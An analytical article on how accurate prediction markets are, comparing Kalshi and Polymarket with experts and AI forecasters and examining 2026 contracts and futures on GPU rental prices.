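Researchers have tested real-money exchanges on much larger samples, though few of the contracts concern AI. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers Kalshi, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers Polymarket, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares the two. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) covers only markets that its author considered potentially useful to people who don't bet, so it leaves out sport and cryptocurrency prices.

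| Study | Sample | Time before resolution | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues | 46,282 Kalshi contracts, 2021 to April 2025 | Up to 10 days before closing | Share of contracts that won at each price |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 588 million Polymarket trades, November 2022 to March 2026 | Any | Return on each purchase if held to the end |
| Le | 353 million trades on both exchanges, to December 2025 | Under an hour to over a month | Curve fitted to prices and outcomes |
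| Asterisk | 5,703 resolved markets on both exchanges, mostly from 2024 to March 2026 | 7, 30 and 90 days | Brier score and calibration error |

Prices on Kalshi were informative and became more accurate each day as closing approached, with a steep improvement on the last day. They also showed a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of their money. These losses matter less to someone who only wants to read the price as a probability, because a large percentage loss can come from a small pricing error. A 5-cent contract that wins 3 per cent of the time loses its buyers 40 per cent on average before fees, but its price is only two percentage points too high.

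On Polymarket the bias was smaller. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost 6 per cent with contracts weighted equally and 19 per cent with contracts weighted by dollars, although the second figure is too uncertain to rule out a gain. The average gap between price and outcome was about a quarter of a percentage point. In the technology category (about 4,300 contracts), buyers of unlikely outcomes lost about 20 per cent under either weighting. Buyers at 90 cents or more gained 0.8 per cent, which is equivalent to contracts priced at 95 cents winning 95.8 per cent of the time.

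Prices nearer the middle of the scale can be further off. Le converts both the price p and the true probability P to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, and fits a straight line:

log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = a + b × log[p ÷ (1 − p)].

If a is zero and b is 1, prices equal probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 per cent. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. At 1.32, with a at zero, a price of 70 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. For political contracts more than a month from closing, b was 1.73, and the same price means 81 per cent.

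This correction may not be useful for questions on export controls, even though they are political. Le's contracts on the Trump administration, probably the most similar group, had values of b from 0.54 to 1.64 at different times before closing, so a price of 70 cents could mean a probability anywhere from 61 to 80 per cent. Bürgi and colleagues also found less bias in politics than in most other categories, but they looked only at the last ten days and gave every contract equal weight, whereas much of Le's effect comes from earlier prices and large trades.

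There is less evidence on Manifold. Prieto cites Manifold's explanation that its calibration page includes only markets with at least 15 traders because having more than that made little difference. Manifold's questions on whether a Chinese training run would pass 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP had 9 and 13 traders, too few for the page, so good calibration on Manifold as a whole is not evidence that those prices were accurate.

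### What a fair comparison with experts needs

A platform and a panel of experts can be compared fairly only if both answer the same questions. Two-thirds of the Kalshi prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. If perfectly calibrated, a price of 95 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.05, while a forecast of 60 per cent has one of 0.24. A market that lists many near-certainties can therefore score far better than an equally skilled panel that answers hard questions. Asterisk could not compare the real-money exchanges with Metaculus and Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped.

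A fair comparison also requires forecasts made on the same date with the same information. Analysts forecast Nvidia's data-centre revenue far better just before the results than ten months before the quarter ended. A market price from the final week would easily beat their early forecast, but so would their own forecast from that week. Comparing a panel that answered once at the start with scores averaged over a question's lifetime, as on Metaculus, is also unfair to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of 38 resolved questions avoided these problems, since experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same tournament.

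Finally, a fair comparison needs enough independent outcomes. Suppose one forecaster expects AI spending to surge and another expects it to slow, and each is equally likely to be right. They disagree in the same way on ten questions, on topics such as Nvidia's revenue, packaging capacity and data-centre power. If spending decides all ten outcomes, the first forecaster has a 1 in 2 chance of winning every question by luck, so ten wins are no better evidence of skill than one. If the outcomes were independent, that chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

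Most sets of questions fall between these extremes. If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5 = 1.8 questions. Even a weak correlation matters in a larger set. With ρ = 0.1, the 64 yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's analysis count as only about nine. The simulation that Metaculus used assumed independent outcomes, so it probably understated how much luck could have affected the score in either direction.

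Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. For the advantage to be twice its standard error, the comparison needs (0.2 ÷ 0.01)² = 400 independent questions. If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it needs 2,200. Nobody has resolved close to that many questions on AI compute.

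Market researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. When Le allowed for related contracts, the standard errors became about 50 times as large as if every trade were independent, which is equivalent to making the sample 2,500 times smaller. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined all the contracts on each event and gave every event equal weight, the 6 per cent loss on cheap contracts became a 4 per cent gain. Even this correction would be incomplete for compute, because it treats a contract on Nvidia's revenue and another on the largest training run as separate events, although the same surge in spending could decide both.

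### Should markets beat experts?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge better than any central planner. A market on chip supply could draw on packaging engineers, memory buyers and people who build data centres, few of whom would join an expert panel. Well-informed traders also have a reason to bet more because money is at stake.

The Jerusalem Post reports on a study of Polymarket in which 44 per cent of the accounts classed as skilled in one sample were still classed as skilled in another, compared with about 10 per cent of actively managed mutual funds in a parallel test. Prices also moved closer to the outcome when skilled traders made up more of the activity. However, only 12 per cent of the accounts with the largest profits did better than random simulations of their trading, so large winnings are often luck.

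People who place large bets are not reliably better informed either. Kalshi prices with the largest average trades were at least as biased as the rest. In Le's data on political contracts, b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades, although Polymarket showed no clear difference.

In theory, too, a price need not equal the traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by Manski in which traders bet everything they have on their preferred side. In that model, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 60 cents is compatible with an average belief of 36 to 84 per cent. In later models, the price equals the average belief if opinions are spread symmetrically and traders limit their bets in a particular way. Real traders may not bet that way, so the accuracy of prices has to be tested.

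Thin trading is an obvious weakness. The median Kalshi contract in the study by Bürgi and colleagues attracted about $9,000 in total, and technology accounted for 1.1 per cent of the money spent on Polymarket. According to an article in Asterisk, a few dozen AI markets had attracted $25 million, mostly on which company would have the best model on a given date. The article's writer, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, considered these markets too poor to guide any decision. That criticism comes from a competitor, but the trading figures support part of it. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Polymarket's least likely outcomes was many times wider than for American shares, and attributed this mainly to a shortage of traders willing to quote prices.

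Thin trading seems to do little harm to accuracy shortly before a market resolves. In the last ten days, only the least-traded fifth of Kalshi contracts showed noticeably more bias than the others. Asterisk found no significant link between trading volume and accuracy in markets that lasted less than 90 days, but in longer markets, more trading went with better accuracy. Most questions about training compute or chip production run for more than 90 days, so thin trading is a disadvantage for them.

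Long-running markets also tie up traders' money, which can distort prices unless the exchange pays interest. Earlier research on InTrade, a now-defunct exchange, found that prices were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones long before closing, but accurate near the end. This could be because traders discount the future payout, and Le's results also show prices closer to 50 per cent when markets are further from closing. Readers can correct for a known bias, but Le groups together all periods over a month, so the results can't show how large the correction should be four years ahead.

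Tied-up capital is unlikely to explain all of the bias. On some Polymarket events, traders can use the same collateral for several outcomes, which lowers the cost of betting against an unlikely one. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the losses on unlikely outcomes were no smaller on these events.

Fees keep prices from being exact, because nobody gains by correcting an error smaller than the fee. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars. That is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.33 cents at 5 cents. Fees of that size could explain errors of a point or two, but not the much larger gaps in political contracts. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan shows that if prices would otherwise equal the true probabilities, a fee on winnings generally changes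 them, while an equal trading fee on both sides does not. Polymarket's bias also appears in markets without reported fees, so fees cannot be the main cause.

The people who know most about the next training run work for the company planning it, and many of them cannot trade on what they know. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, which shows that some insiders do trade but also gives others a strong reason not to. These restrictions only weakly favor expert panels over markets, because a panel member from the same company would have to keep the same secrets. Insiders who trade make the price more accurate, but outsiders who expect to lose to them may leave, taking their money and information out of the market.

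The case for markets is stronger for questions that resolve within a few weeks than for questions about 2030. Traders can react to news within minutes, while a panel may not meet again for months. Over several years, this advantage shrinks and the cost of holding a position grows. Asterisk concludes that even if busy markets are more accurate than older forecasting methods, the exchanges have not shown it. The Kalshi samples also end before the exchange listed contracts on GPU rental prices.

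### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, which would help with the shortage of forecasters on technical subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives language models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the other half are generated from databases, such as whether an economic indicator will have risen by a given date. The answers cannot be in the models' training data because the events have not happened yet.

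*How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reports that superforecasters led in October 2025 with a Brier score of 0.081. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year, behind many models. If the models kept improving at the same rate, the best would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

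The comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was not fair. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the model, and the two had no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question and linked the two through other models. GPT-4.5 was also given the market's forecast for each market question and mostly copied it, so its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. ForecastBench now reports results on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where 50 per cent corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4.5 is almost two years old, so the gap between it and the superforecasters is a poor guide to what current models can do.

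Metaculus has compared people and bots more directly by giving its Pro Forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. The team of Pros beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points per question on the platform's Peer score. In one quarter the lead was small enough to be due to chance. By May 2026 the best bots were close to the community prediction in accuracy but still behind the Pros, and Metaculus projected that they would catch up with the Pros around June 2027.

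These results may not apply to questions about compute. ForecastBench has no numerical questions, so it cannot test whether a model would give a sensible range for the largest training run of 2030. A model that copies the market also adds nothing on a question where the market has only a dozen traders. The Manifold bot misjudged how close DeepSeek-V3 was to 10²⁶ FLOP because it made an arithmetic error. Current models should rarely make that mistake, but they would still have to guess the size of training runs that developers have not described.

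## Contracts on the rental price of chips, 2026

Prediction markets are most useful for questions that resolve within a few weeks, and early in 2026 Polymarket and Kalshi began listing such questions about AI chips. Polymarket's first contracts on the hourly rent of an Nvidia H100 ran from 2 February, and Kalshi had one for the end of March. By July Kalshi covered five Nvidia chips, including the A100 (the H100's predecessor), H100, H200 and B200, while Polymarket covered three. Index companies publish the rents daily, so traders don't have to wait for an outside estimate, whereas people who forecast training runs do.

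### What the contracts pay for

Kalshi's contracts have weekly or monthly terms and extend up to a year ahead. Each is a bet on whether a chip's rental price will be above a fixed level, called the strike. On 6 August, a contract on whether the H200's average rental price over August would be above $5 an hour cost 30 cents (Roberts 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). Other contracts use the price on a single day.

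Kalshi settles these contracts on the index of Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents. *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026*, from Robinhood, a broker that passes its customers' orders to Kalshi and other exchanges, sets out the terms. Values count to the nearest cent, and later revisions have no effect. If Ornn has no data for the period, every price strike resolves "no", even one far below the current rent. Ornn's employees and anyone with material non-public information about the price may not trade. A cloud company about to raise its rates could well have such information, so this rule may exclude some of the best-informed traders and some of the firms with the most reason to hedge.

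Polymarket's first contracts used a different index and rule. According to their terms, which appear on the market-tracking site Struct, they would pay if Silicon Data's H100 index reached the strike on any day between 2 February and 30 April. They would pay even if Silicon Data later corrected the value that reached the strike, so one faulty figure could decide the outcome.

The price of a contract like this is the probability that the index will touch a level, which is higher than the probability that it will end at or beyond that level. In Accrue's *Will the Silicon Data H100 Index (SDH100RT) hit $2.20 (LOW)* (2026), a snapshot taken before the April deadline, traders gave the index a 29.5 per cent chance of reaching $2.75. If the index is as likely to rise as to fall from any level, half of the paths that touch $2.75 finish below it, so the chance of ending April at $2.75 or more was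 about 15 per cent.

Polymarket later switched to Ornn's index. Its H200 contract for the end of May, also on Struct, already used it. *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices* (Denk and Shehdula, 2026), a study by the data company Allium, confirms that both exchanges were settling contracts on Ornn's data by late July. Polymarket has also listed year-end brackets, which pay if the rental price finishes within a given range. In August its American exchange filed to list more contracts (Breen, *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*), including one that pays if Ornn's H100 index is at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027.

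### Why indexes for the same chip differ

Ornn says it uses only completed transactions at spot prices, the prices for immediate use (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Galaxy, an investor in Ornn, adds in *Backing Ornn* that the data arrive in real time and cover several regions. Silicon Data uses a broader range of prices. When it launched its H100 index, it described 3.5 million price points from a variety of rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences between H100 configurations (Silicon Data, 2025).

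SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract, and publishes the range that covers the middle half of the answers. It argues that most rental business takes place on contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices that never appear in listings. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly composite index, which is a weighted average of prices from many providers, combined for the H100 with survey data. The index gives hyperscale clouds more weight than marketplaces or neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

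All of these methods have weaknesses. A completed transaction proves that somebody paid the price, but the mix of transactions changes from day to day. Suppose four-fifths of Monday's rentals are basic machines at $2 an hour and one-fifth are well-connected clusters at $3, for an average of $2.20. If Tuesday's rentals are split evenly, the average rises 14 per cent to $2.50 although no provider has changed a price. SemiAnalysis designed its composite to resist such jumps. The composite rejects implausible moves and, when a provider's price is missing, carries forward the last one for a limited time. The H100 index that CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced in July has similar rules for stale data and outliers.

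Listed prices have the opposite problem, because they can stay still while the market moves. Providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent without a commitment, usually fix a price and change it only when too many or too few of their machines are in use. SemiAnalysis's own figures for the H100 show what can happen in a shortage:

| Month | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
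| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38 per cent between October and March, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell by 1 per cent. The composite's heavy weighting of hyperscale clouds probably explains most of the difference. A forecaster who correctly predicted the shortage could still have lost money on a contract tied to the composite.

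The two indexes that the exchanges have used also differed widely. Silicon Data's H100 index reached $2.35 in February and apparently stayed above $2.20 through March. In March, Kalshi's contracts on Ornn's index implied a rent of about $1.70, according to *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the data company Dune. The gap was therefore at least 50 cents, or 29 per cent of the lower figure. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reported a 29 per cent gap, but between an index of neocloud transactions and the median advertised rate of $3.53.

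### From contracts to a forward curve

The prices of several Kalshi contracts for the same period together give a probability distribution for the rental price. The mean of that distribution can serve as a point on a forward curve, which shows the expected price at each future date. The August H200 contract for a rental price above $5.00 cost 30 cents, implying a 30 per cent chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the contracts for $4.00, $4.50 and $5.50 cost 80, 55 and 10 cents. The probability that the rental price falls between two of these levels is the difference between the two contract prices. The chance of a rental price between $4.50 and $5.00 would then be 55 minus 30, or 25 per cent.

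| Average rent in August | Probability | Midpoint | Probability × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 or less | 100 − 80 = 20% | $3.75 | $0.750 |
| $4.00–4.50 | 80 − 55 = 25% | $4.25 | $1.063 |
| $4.50–5.00 | 55 − 30 = 25% | $4.75 | $1.188 |
| $5.00–5.50 | 30 − 10 = 20% | $5.25 | $1.050 |
| Above $5.50 | 10% | $5.75 | $0.575 |
| Total | 100% | | $4.63 |

There is a shortcut. Start from the lowest midpoint and add, for each contract, the gap between strikes multiplied by the contract's price:

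3.75 + 0.50 × (0.80 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 4.625.

An error of one cent in any contract's price therefore moves the mean by half a cent.

The lowest and highest bands have no outer limit, so their midpoints are guesses. If rents above $5.50 average $6.50 instead of $5.75, the mean rises to $4.70. If rents below $4.00 average $3.25, the mean falls to $4.53. An exchange can reduce this uncertainty by listing more strikes at both ends, though few people may trade them. The median is less sensitive to guesses about these bands. It is the rent that has a 50 per cent chance of being exceeded, which is one-fifth of the way from $4.50 to $5.00, or $4.60.

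Fees also make prices inexact, but they matter less than the tails. According to OddsReference, Kalshi charges a trader about 1.5 cents for accepting an offer at a price of 30 cents, and charges the trader who made the offer a quarter of that. If all four prices in the example were wrong by their full fees in the same direction, the mean would move by only 2.5 cents. Wide gaps between buying and selling prices can have a larger effect, since errors of 5 cents in the same direction on all four contracts would move the mean by 10 cents.

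Kalshi repeats this kind of calculation for successive weeks and months, and an algorithm joins the results into one curve, as The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* explains. On such a curve, a contract on August's average price belongs in the middle of the month, and a contract on the price on 31 August belongs at the end. Kalshi (2026) launched curves for the B200, H200 and A100 on 15 July. Nobody can trade the curves, but two companies could use one as a reference price for a private deal. Kalshi says the curves have the "wisdom-of-the-crowd accuracy" of prediction markets, which assumes that many people are trading the contracts behind them.

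The underlying prices are sometimes too inconsistent for this. Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Dec 31, 2026* had these prices in late June:

| H200 rent at the end of 2026 | Price of "yes" | Implied probability of the band up to the next strike |
|---|---|---|
| Above $5.19 | 85 cents | 58% |
| Above $5.49 | 27 cents | 11% |
| Above $5.79 | 16 cents | −1% |
| Above $6.09 | 17 cents | 4% |
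| Above $6.39 | 13 cents | – |

One band has a negative probability, which is impossible, and another, only 30 cents wide, has more than half of the total probability six months ahead. The most likely explanation is that some of these prices came from old trades. An algorithm can smooth out these irregularities, but the curve then depends partly on the smoothing method. Armani calculated rents only from strikes that had traded, and in some weeks too few had traded to calculate a rent.

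### How much people trade, and how accurate the prices are

According to Roberts, Allium counted $4.4 million in notional volume on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket up to 27 July. Notional volume normally counts each contract at its full $1 payout, so buyers paid much less than these totals. Traders still held about 517,000 contracts on Kalshi and 130,000 shares on Polymarket.

Allium's total for Polymarket seems to leave out the early contracts on Silicon Data's index. Accrue's snapshot shows $462,000 of trading in the February-to-April series alone, more than Allium's figure for the whole exchange. If the two counts are comparable and do not overlap, Polymarket's total was about $750,000, and Kalshi's was six times as large rather than 15 times. Even the popular contracts had few participants. One strike in Polymarket's early series had $120,000 of trading from 173 traders, according to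 Struct.

These amounts are small compared with what AI companies spend. A company that rents 1,000 H200s at $5 an hour each for a 30-day month pays $3.6 million, and an increase of 50 cents an hour would cost it another $360,000. To cover that increase, it would need 360,000 contracts paying $1 each, or 70 per cent of all the contracts open on Kalshi in late July. A contract with a strike of $5 pays the same whether the rent is $5.01 or $7, so to cover larger increases the company would have to buy another 360,000 contracts with a strike of $5.50, another 360,000 with a strike of $6, and so on.

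Allium also tested the forecasts on six completed weekly markets for the B200, according to Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026). Two days before settlement, the forecast from Kalshi's prices differed from the final price by a median of 10 per cent. But it was within 2.2 per cent of the index's value at the time, which suggests that traders were mostly copying the index.

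That allows a comparison with the no-change forecast. If the final rent was $6.00 and Kalshi's forecast was $5.40, or 10 per cent too low, the index two days before settlement must have been between about $5.28 and $5.52. Someone who simply repeated the index would have been 8 to 12 per cent too low. In these six markets, therefore, Kalshi's traders seem to have added little or nothing to the publicly available index. Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, points out that six contracts are too few for a firm conclusion and that traders were still learning.

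Traders may have had little chance of doing better, because an error of 10 per cent is very large for a two-day forecast. If the index typically moved 10 per cent every two days, and each move was independent of the last, it would typically move about 37 per cent in four weeks. Ornn's B200 index fell only 13 per cent in the four weeks from 20 July. One period is weak evidence, but some of the short-term movement may be noise that soon reverses, perhaps because the mix of transactions changes. If so, a forecast closer to the index's recent average would be more accurate than both the latest value and Kalshi's traders. Anyone with a few months of Ornn's data could test this.

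### The price rise of early 2026

The rise in H100 rents at the start of 2026 is a harder test because it reversed a long decline. SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year contracts had fallen from $2.70–3.40 in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. Most observers expected prices to keep falling, since Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do the same work more cheaply. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that a GPU would stay useful for six years.

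Instead, demand rose sharply as programmers adopted AI agents and companies made more use of freely downloadable models. Memory prices also soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. By March, according to SemiAnalysis, spare H100s were almost impossible to find on any terms.

Starting from October's midpoint of $1.70, the usual baselines would have given these forecasts for March:

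| Forecast for March 2026 | One-year H100 rent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since early 2023 (−21% a year) | $1.54 | 34% too low |
| No change | $1.70 | 28% too low |
| Outcome (midpoint) | $2.35 | – |

The no-change forecast did slightly better, as one might expect for a price that can change direction. People who expected the newer chips to push rental prices down faster than before would have done worse than both forecasts.

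Polymarket's traders do not seem to have foreseen the rise either. Silicon Data's index was presumably between $2.20 and $2.35 when the contracts opened on 2 February, since Polymarket offered $2.20 as a fall and $2.35 as a rise. Accrue's list of positions in the contract on a fall to $2.20 includes a few small purchases at prices implying a 61 to 66 per cent chance. These are undated but probably come from the first weeks, because larger purchases at 4 to 10 cents fit the period after rents had risen. Traders could have paid the higher prices without expecting a downward trend, because the index only had to touch a level just below its current value, but they would hardly have done so if they had expected the coming shortage.

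The index rose instead. Orrery's *Will the Silicon Data H100 Index (SDH100RT) hit $2.35 (HIGH)* (2026), a contract with $27,800 of trading, shows that it reached $2.35 before the end of February. It later passed $2.50. When Accrue took its snapshot, traders gave the index a 6 per cent chance of reaching $3.00 by the end of April and a 4 per cent chance of falling to $2.20.

Kalshi's early contracts covered such short periods that they hardly tested traders' ability to forecast. Before the end of March, traders gave a 95 per cent chance that Ornn's H100 index would be above $1.49 (Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 compute on Mar 31, 2026*). In the April series, "above $1.95" was at one point priced at 92 cents and "above $1.91" at 63 cents, although any value above $1.95 is also above $1.91. Manifold's prices for Chinese training runs contained the same kind of contradiction.

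Ornn's figures rose much more than Silicon Data's. The investor Tunguz noted in the spring that Ornn's B200 index had risen from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The gap between the B200 and the H200 had widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's rent rose from $2.03 to $3.15. By the time of Polymarket's *GPU rental prices (H100) hit___ by May 31?*, Ornn's H100 index had reached $3.20, almost double the rent that Kalshi's contracts had implied in March.

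That May series was a better forecast than its trading volume of $3,616 would suggest. Traders gave an 84 per cent chance that the H100's rental price would fall to $3.00 and a 34 per cent chance that it would rise to $3.50. By August, the rental price implied on Kalshi was about $2.75. But the contracts ended in May, so the later fall does not show that the traders were right about prices up to then.

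SemiAnalysis made its forecast in the spring, after most of the rise in one-year H100 rents. It concluded that GPU rents were "more likely to continue rising than falling", because customers were earning far more from AI tools than they paid for them. It suggested watching how quickly new Blackwell clusters came into use, whether the shortage of chips and memory got worse, and how fast AI developers' revenue grew. The forecast was right about the direction at least until August, when rents on Kalshi were well above their March level for every chip. But SemiAnalysis gave no figure, date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast. The company also arranges rentals and sells price data, so it has good information and a financial interest in an active market.

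Shareholders in companies that rent out GPUs were more pessimistic. When SemiAnalysis wrote, the share prices of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their range for the previous 6 to 12 months. These investors had far more money at stake than Polymarket's traders, and they too seem to have expected a surplus of chips. Share prices also reflect debt and other risks, so they are only indirect evidence about expected rents.

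### August forecasts and the autumn

By August the exchanges offered longer-term contracts. Roberts reported that Kalshi's forward curves suggested fairly constant rental prices. On 17 August Ornn's index stood at $6.17 for the B200 and $4.99 for the H200. According to Armani, Polymarket's traders gave the B200 a 65 per cent chance of finishing the year below $6.00 and the H200 a 60 per cent chance of finishing below $5.00. They gave the B200 only a 5 per cent chance of finishing below $3.50, so they expected rental prices to stay level or fall a little.

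In late June, traders gave an 85 per cent chance of a year-end H200 rent above $5.19, but in August they gave only a 40 per cent chance of $5.00 or more. Some of the difference may come from comparing thinly traded contracts on two exchanges. The outcome of the Kalshi contract on August's average was hard to predict, because the index was one cent below the $5 strike just after the middle of the month.

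The B200's rental price then rose steeply, reaching $9.52 on 28 November according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table compares that price with simple forecasts that anyone could have made on 17 August.

| Forecast made on 17 August | B200 rent on 28 November | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The rise since early March continues | about $11.40 | 20% too high |
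| No change | $6.17 | 35% too low |
| The fall since 20 July continues | about $3.70 | 61% too low |
| EconoTimes' figure | $9.52 | – |

Trend extrapolation was either the best or the worst of these forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster used the past five months or the past four weeks. The choice of period matters more for rental prices than for training compute, which has risen for so long that most reasonable periods give an upward trend.

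Polymarket's forecast of a 65 per cent chance that the rent will end the year below $6.00 now looks poor. The rent would have to fall 37 per cent from $9.52 in under five weeks. EconoTimes calls the $9.52 an implied price, and Ornn's index may be lower. But even if the two differed by as much as the H100 measures did in October, Ornn's index would still be about $7.40. If the rent ends the year above $6.00, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast.

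The H100's rental price was much steadier, at least until mid-autumn. Kalshi's contracts implied about $2.75 in August, and the neocloud transaction index was $2.74 in mid-October. If the two measures are comparable, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a shortage will affect all chips equally. In the week to 28 November, for example, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 but fell for the newer B300.

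### Duffie's doubts and Kalshi's reply

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, expects compute to be a $10 trillion industry by 2030, with a futures market 10 to 15 times as large. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, doubts that Kalshi will run that market. In Roberts's article, Duffie sees only "a narrow lane" for forward curves from prediction markets. Large buyers want to transfer large amounts of risk, and Duffie argues that Kalshi lacks the infrastructure and its traders lack the capital to do this safely. He expects established futures exchanges, such as CME, and banks that arrange private swaps to take most of the business.

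Nicole Kagan, Kalshi's head of research, replied that the company is not trying to compete across the whole market. She argues that Kalshi can create new contracts quickly, which gives it data useful to its own business and to the rest of the financial industry. Kalshi says its work on compute futures is still in its first stage.

Kagan's reply partly answers Duffie's objection, since a market can be too small for hedging and still produce a useful forecast. Duffie's argument is about who can carry large risks, and he does not claim that Kalshi's prices are wrong. But capital also affects accuracy, because someone who knows a price is wrong has little reason to correct it if only a few hundred dollars are on offer. Kalshi's B200 forecasts have not yet been more accurate than simply using the current index value as the forecast, so the data advantage has not yet been shown.

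Roberts recalls a West Coast exchange that tried to launch futures on California almonds, but the industry struggled to agree on a standard product and too few speculators came to trade. GPU rentals may be similarly hard to standardise, because rents vary with location, network speed and reliability. Benzinga objects that a futures market doesn't need identical goods, only a benchmark that moves closely with customers' costs. That is a fair point, but it means a hedge works only if its index tracks what the customer pays. A company that renewed a one-year H100 contract in March paid about 38 per cent more than it would have in October, and a hedge tied to SemiAnalysis's composite index would have paid it nothing.

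A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) in August suggests that the exchanges may also have chosen the wrong product. Most of their customers are private individuals who prefer to bet on sport, elections or cryptocurrency. Most businesses buy finished AI services, so they care less about GPU rental prices than about the price of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. The column argues that event contracts could suit these businesses because an exchange can list a separate contract for each model. But Kalshi's contract on the price of OpenAI's tokens had almost no trading, and its contracts on memory prices, which opened on 1 August, had attracted $13,000 by 19 August.

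## Regulators and the public price of compute, August to December 2026

The established exchanges that Duffie expects to win the compute market began preparing for it in the spring. CME Group (2026), which runs several large US futures exchanges, announced on 12 May that it would work with Silicon Data to list futures on GPU rental prices. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced a similar plan with Ornn a week later, and a smaller company, Architect Financial Technologies, followed on 28 May, according to a law firm's guide to the subject, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026).

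In August, CME scheduled the launch of futures on the H100 and the B200 for 5 October, provided the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, raised no objection. Two months after that date, the futures are still not trading.

### How the futures would work

A future fixes a price today for a settlement at a later date. Under the terms in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month. Nobody delivers any computing time. CME would settle the contracts in cash, using Silicon Data's index for the chip. At a rent of $2.50 an hour, one contract is worth

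730 × $2.50 = $1,825,

and a 10-cent move in the rent changes that by 730 × $0.10 = $73. If the rent rises, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and if it falls, the buyer pays the seller.

A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a month could therefore buy 1,000 futures at $2.50. The table compares these futures with 365,000 event contracts that each pay $1 if the rent is above $2.50, together enough to cover a 50-cent rise.

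| Rent at settlement | Change in the company's costs | Gain on 1,000 futures | Payout from 365,000 event contracts, before their purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | −$73,000 | −$73,000 | $0 |
| $2.51 | +$7,300 | +$7,300 | $365,000 |
| $3.00 | +$365,000 | +$365,000 | $365,000 |
| $4.00 | +$1,095,000 | +$1,095,000 | $365,000 |

The futures match the company's costs at all four rents if its own rent moves with the index, but the event contracts match them at only one.

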